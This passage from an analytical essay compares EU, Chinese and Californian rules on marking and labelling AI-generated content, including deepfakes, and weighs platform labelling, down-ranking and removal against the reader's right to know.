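The law also requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone accepts editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, not just a spelling check. This exception makes sense for readers, because an editor can prevent or correct an error, which a label can't. The exception does not cover deepfakes.

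The guidelines also address the minor edits that caused trouble on Instagram. A developer doesn't have to mark a picture if its tool only removed dust spots caused by a dirty lens, but must mark it if the tool added or removed objects or people in a way that changes the picture's meaning.

A platform that just distributes other people's content is not a deployer, and the Commission only encourages it to preserve marks and labels. Its duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and other public interests. The DSA lists prominent markings on realistic fakes, whether or not they were made with AI, as one possible measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the DSA does not directly require these markings, although later guidance makes them a clear expectation.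 The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections, for instance, recommend keeping labels on posts when users reshare them.

A deepfake can therefore reach a viewer in the EU without a label and without anyone clearly breaking a rule. The AI developer has marked the file, the person who posted it is exempt, and the platform has no fixed duty to read the mark. A large platform that routinely ignored such marks might still breach its general duty to reduce risks, but that would be much harder to prove than a missing label.

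Regulators have more power over developers and professional users. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can act on complaints, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission announced on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code asks developers for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least part of it. The Commission lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic under the section on marking, but not TikTok, X or X's sister company xAI.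 Only three of the ten AI tools in the September upload tests came from companies on that list. Companies not on it must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

### Chinese and Californian rules

China and California have chosen different divisions of labour.

| Party | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Hidden marks and a way to detect them, from 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | Hidden marks, plus visible labels on many kinds of content, from 1 September 2025 | Hidden marks and a free checking tool, from 2 August 2026 |
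| People who post | Visible labels on deepfakes, for professional use only | Must declare AI-generated content | No duty under this law |
| Large platforms | Markings named as a possible measure | Must check metadata and add labels | Must display origin records and not knowingly strip them, from 1 January 2027 |
| Camera makers | No duty | No duty | Must offer signed origin records on new devices, from 1 January 2028 |

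China places the heaviest duty on platforms. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must label the post as AI-generated. If the metadata doesn't identify it but the user declares that it is AI-generated, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected. These grades reflect the strength of the evidence better than a single label would, though viewers have to notice the difference between similar tags. They may also encourage platforms to label too much, since a company that fears punishment for missing a fake can protect itself by labeling doubtful footage "suspected".

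California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound from AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but not text. An amendment signed in October 2025 postponed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. These duties could break the deadlock between camera makers and publications over adopting Content Credentials. From 2027, large platforms must let users inspect surviving provenance records, including those from cameras. Journalists and other specialists will probably benefit first.

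### Ranking, blocking and removal

Besides labeling suspicious posts, platforms could rank them lower so that fewer people see them, block them at upload, or remove them. Removal protects viewers even if they notice nothing, just as a passkey protects a bank customer. It also works where warnings about deepfakes fall short, because a video can't influence someone who has never seen it.

Platforms already report removing much more synthetic media than they label. The DSA requires them to file a statement of reasons when they restrict a post. Sekwenz examined 153 million statements about content classified as "synthetic media", covering September 2023 to April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for lower rankings and 1.4 million for labels. The figures can't show how many posts platforms removed because AI had made them, since a synthetic picture may also be spam or pornography.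 Platforms may also label many posts without filing a statement.

Researchers can inspect this database on behalf of everyone else, as they can a certificate log, but it is a weaker check. Chrome rejects a certificate that is missing from the logs, whereas a removal takes effect even if the platform describes it badly or doesn't report it.

Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups raised a more basic objection, that platforms might abuse the power to decide what people see. The fear is reasonable, because a platform earns money from popular posts and so has a reason to be lenient with a fake that attracts millions of views. It may also want to please a government that could fine it. Users are less likely to notice that a post has been ranked lower than that it has been removed, since they may just think that nobody liked it. Sekwenz argues that users need to know why a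 platform classified their content as AI-made and have a real chance to challenge the decision.

AI origin is also a poor reason for removal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI-made pictures are meant to deceive. A platform that removed all 1,000 would delete 950 harmless ones, including satire and illustrations, and would leave every miscaptioned photograph in place. An AI mark is more useful as a reason to check a picture. If someone posts a marked picture as a photograph of a current disaster and it is spreading fast, a platform could limit its reach for a few hours while a person examines it. A mistake would delay an honest person's post, which matters for news but is less serious than removal.

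Meta, by contrast, plans to limit the reach of AI content that creators don't disclose, whether or not it is harmful. That should increase the number of labels. But a flood picture disclosed as AI-made could keep its reach even if the caption presents the flood as real.

Where the harm is clear, the law can address it directly. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A label would do little for the person in such a picture, who is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake. The European Commission also states that a label should not influence whether authorities consider content illegal.

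### The reader's right to know

The case for labels rests on informed choice as well as protection. Most shoppers ignore the ingredients list on a packet of biscuits, but someone with a nut allergy needs it, and others may want to avoid palm oil. A reader may want to know when AI made a picture because she prefers to support human photographers, or because she doesn't want to be moved to tears by an invented child's face. The Commission's reasons for Article 50 include personal autonomy and informed decisions. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, most people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, and they are entitled to that information even if it doesn't help them judge posts more accurately.

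This argument is weaker because labels can do harm. In the same experiment, labels made people doubt some true claims and believe more false captions on real photographs. Too many labels could also make people overlook the useful ones. When Meta signed the EU's code, it warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", as the trade publication PPC Land reported. Meta has an interest in having fewer duties, but the research on habituation gives its warning some support.

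A right to know justifies making the information easy to find for anyone who wants it, but it does not require a prominent notice on every retouched holiday photograph. EU law takes roughly this approach, requiring hidden marks on most generated content and visible labels mainly on deepfakes.

A right to know does not create a duty to check. If a fraudster puts a small "AI-generated" tag on a fake charity appeal and a donor misses it, the tag doesn't make the loss her fault. US banking rules already protect careless customers in this way. According to Herley, a customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it is liable for at most $50, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. The bank bears the rest of the loss, which gives it a reason to prevent fraud. Lawmakers could not simply copy this rule for fake pictures, because a false belief has no obvious price and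 many companies may have handled the file. But they could apply the same principle to paid advertisements, where the platform knows who paid, has time to check before publication and earns money from the advertisement.
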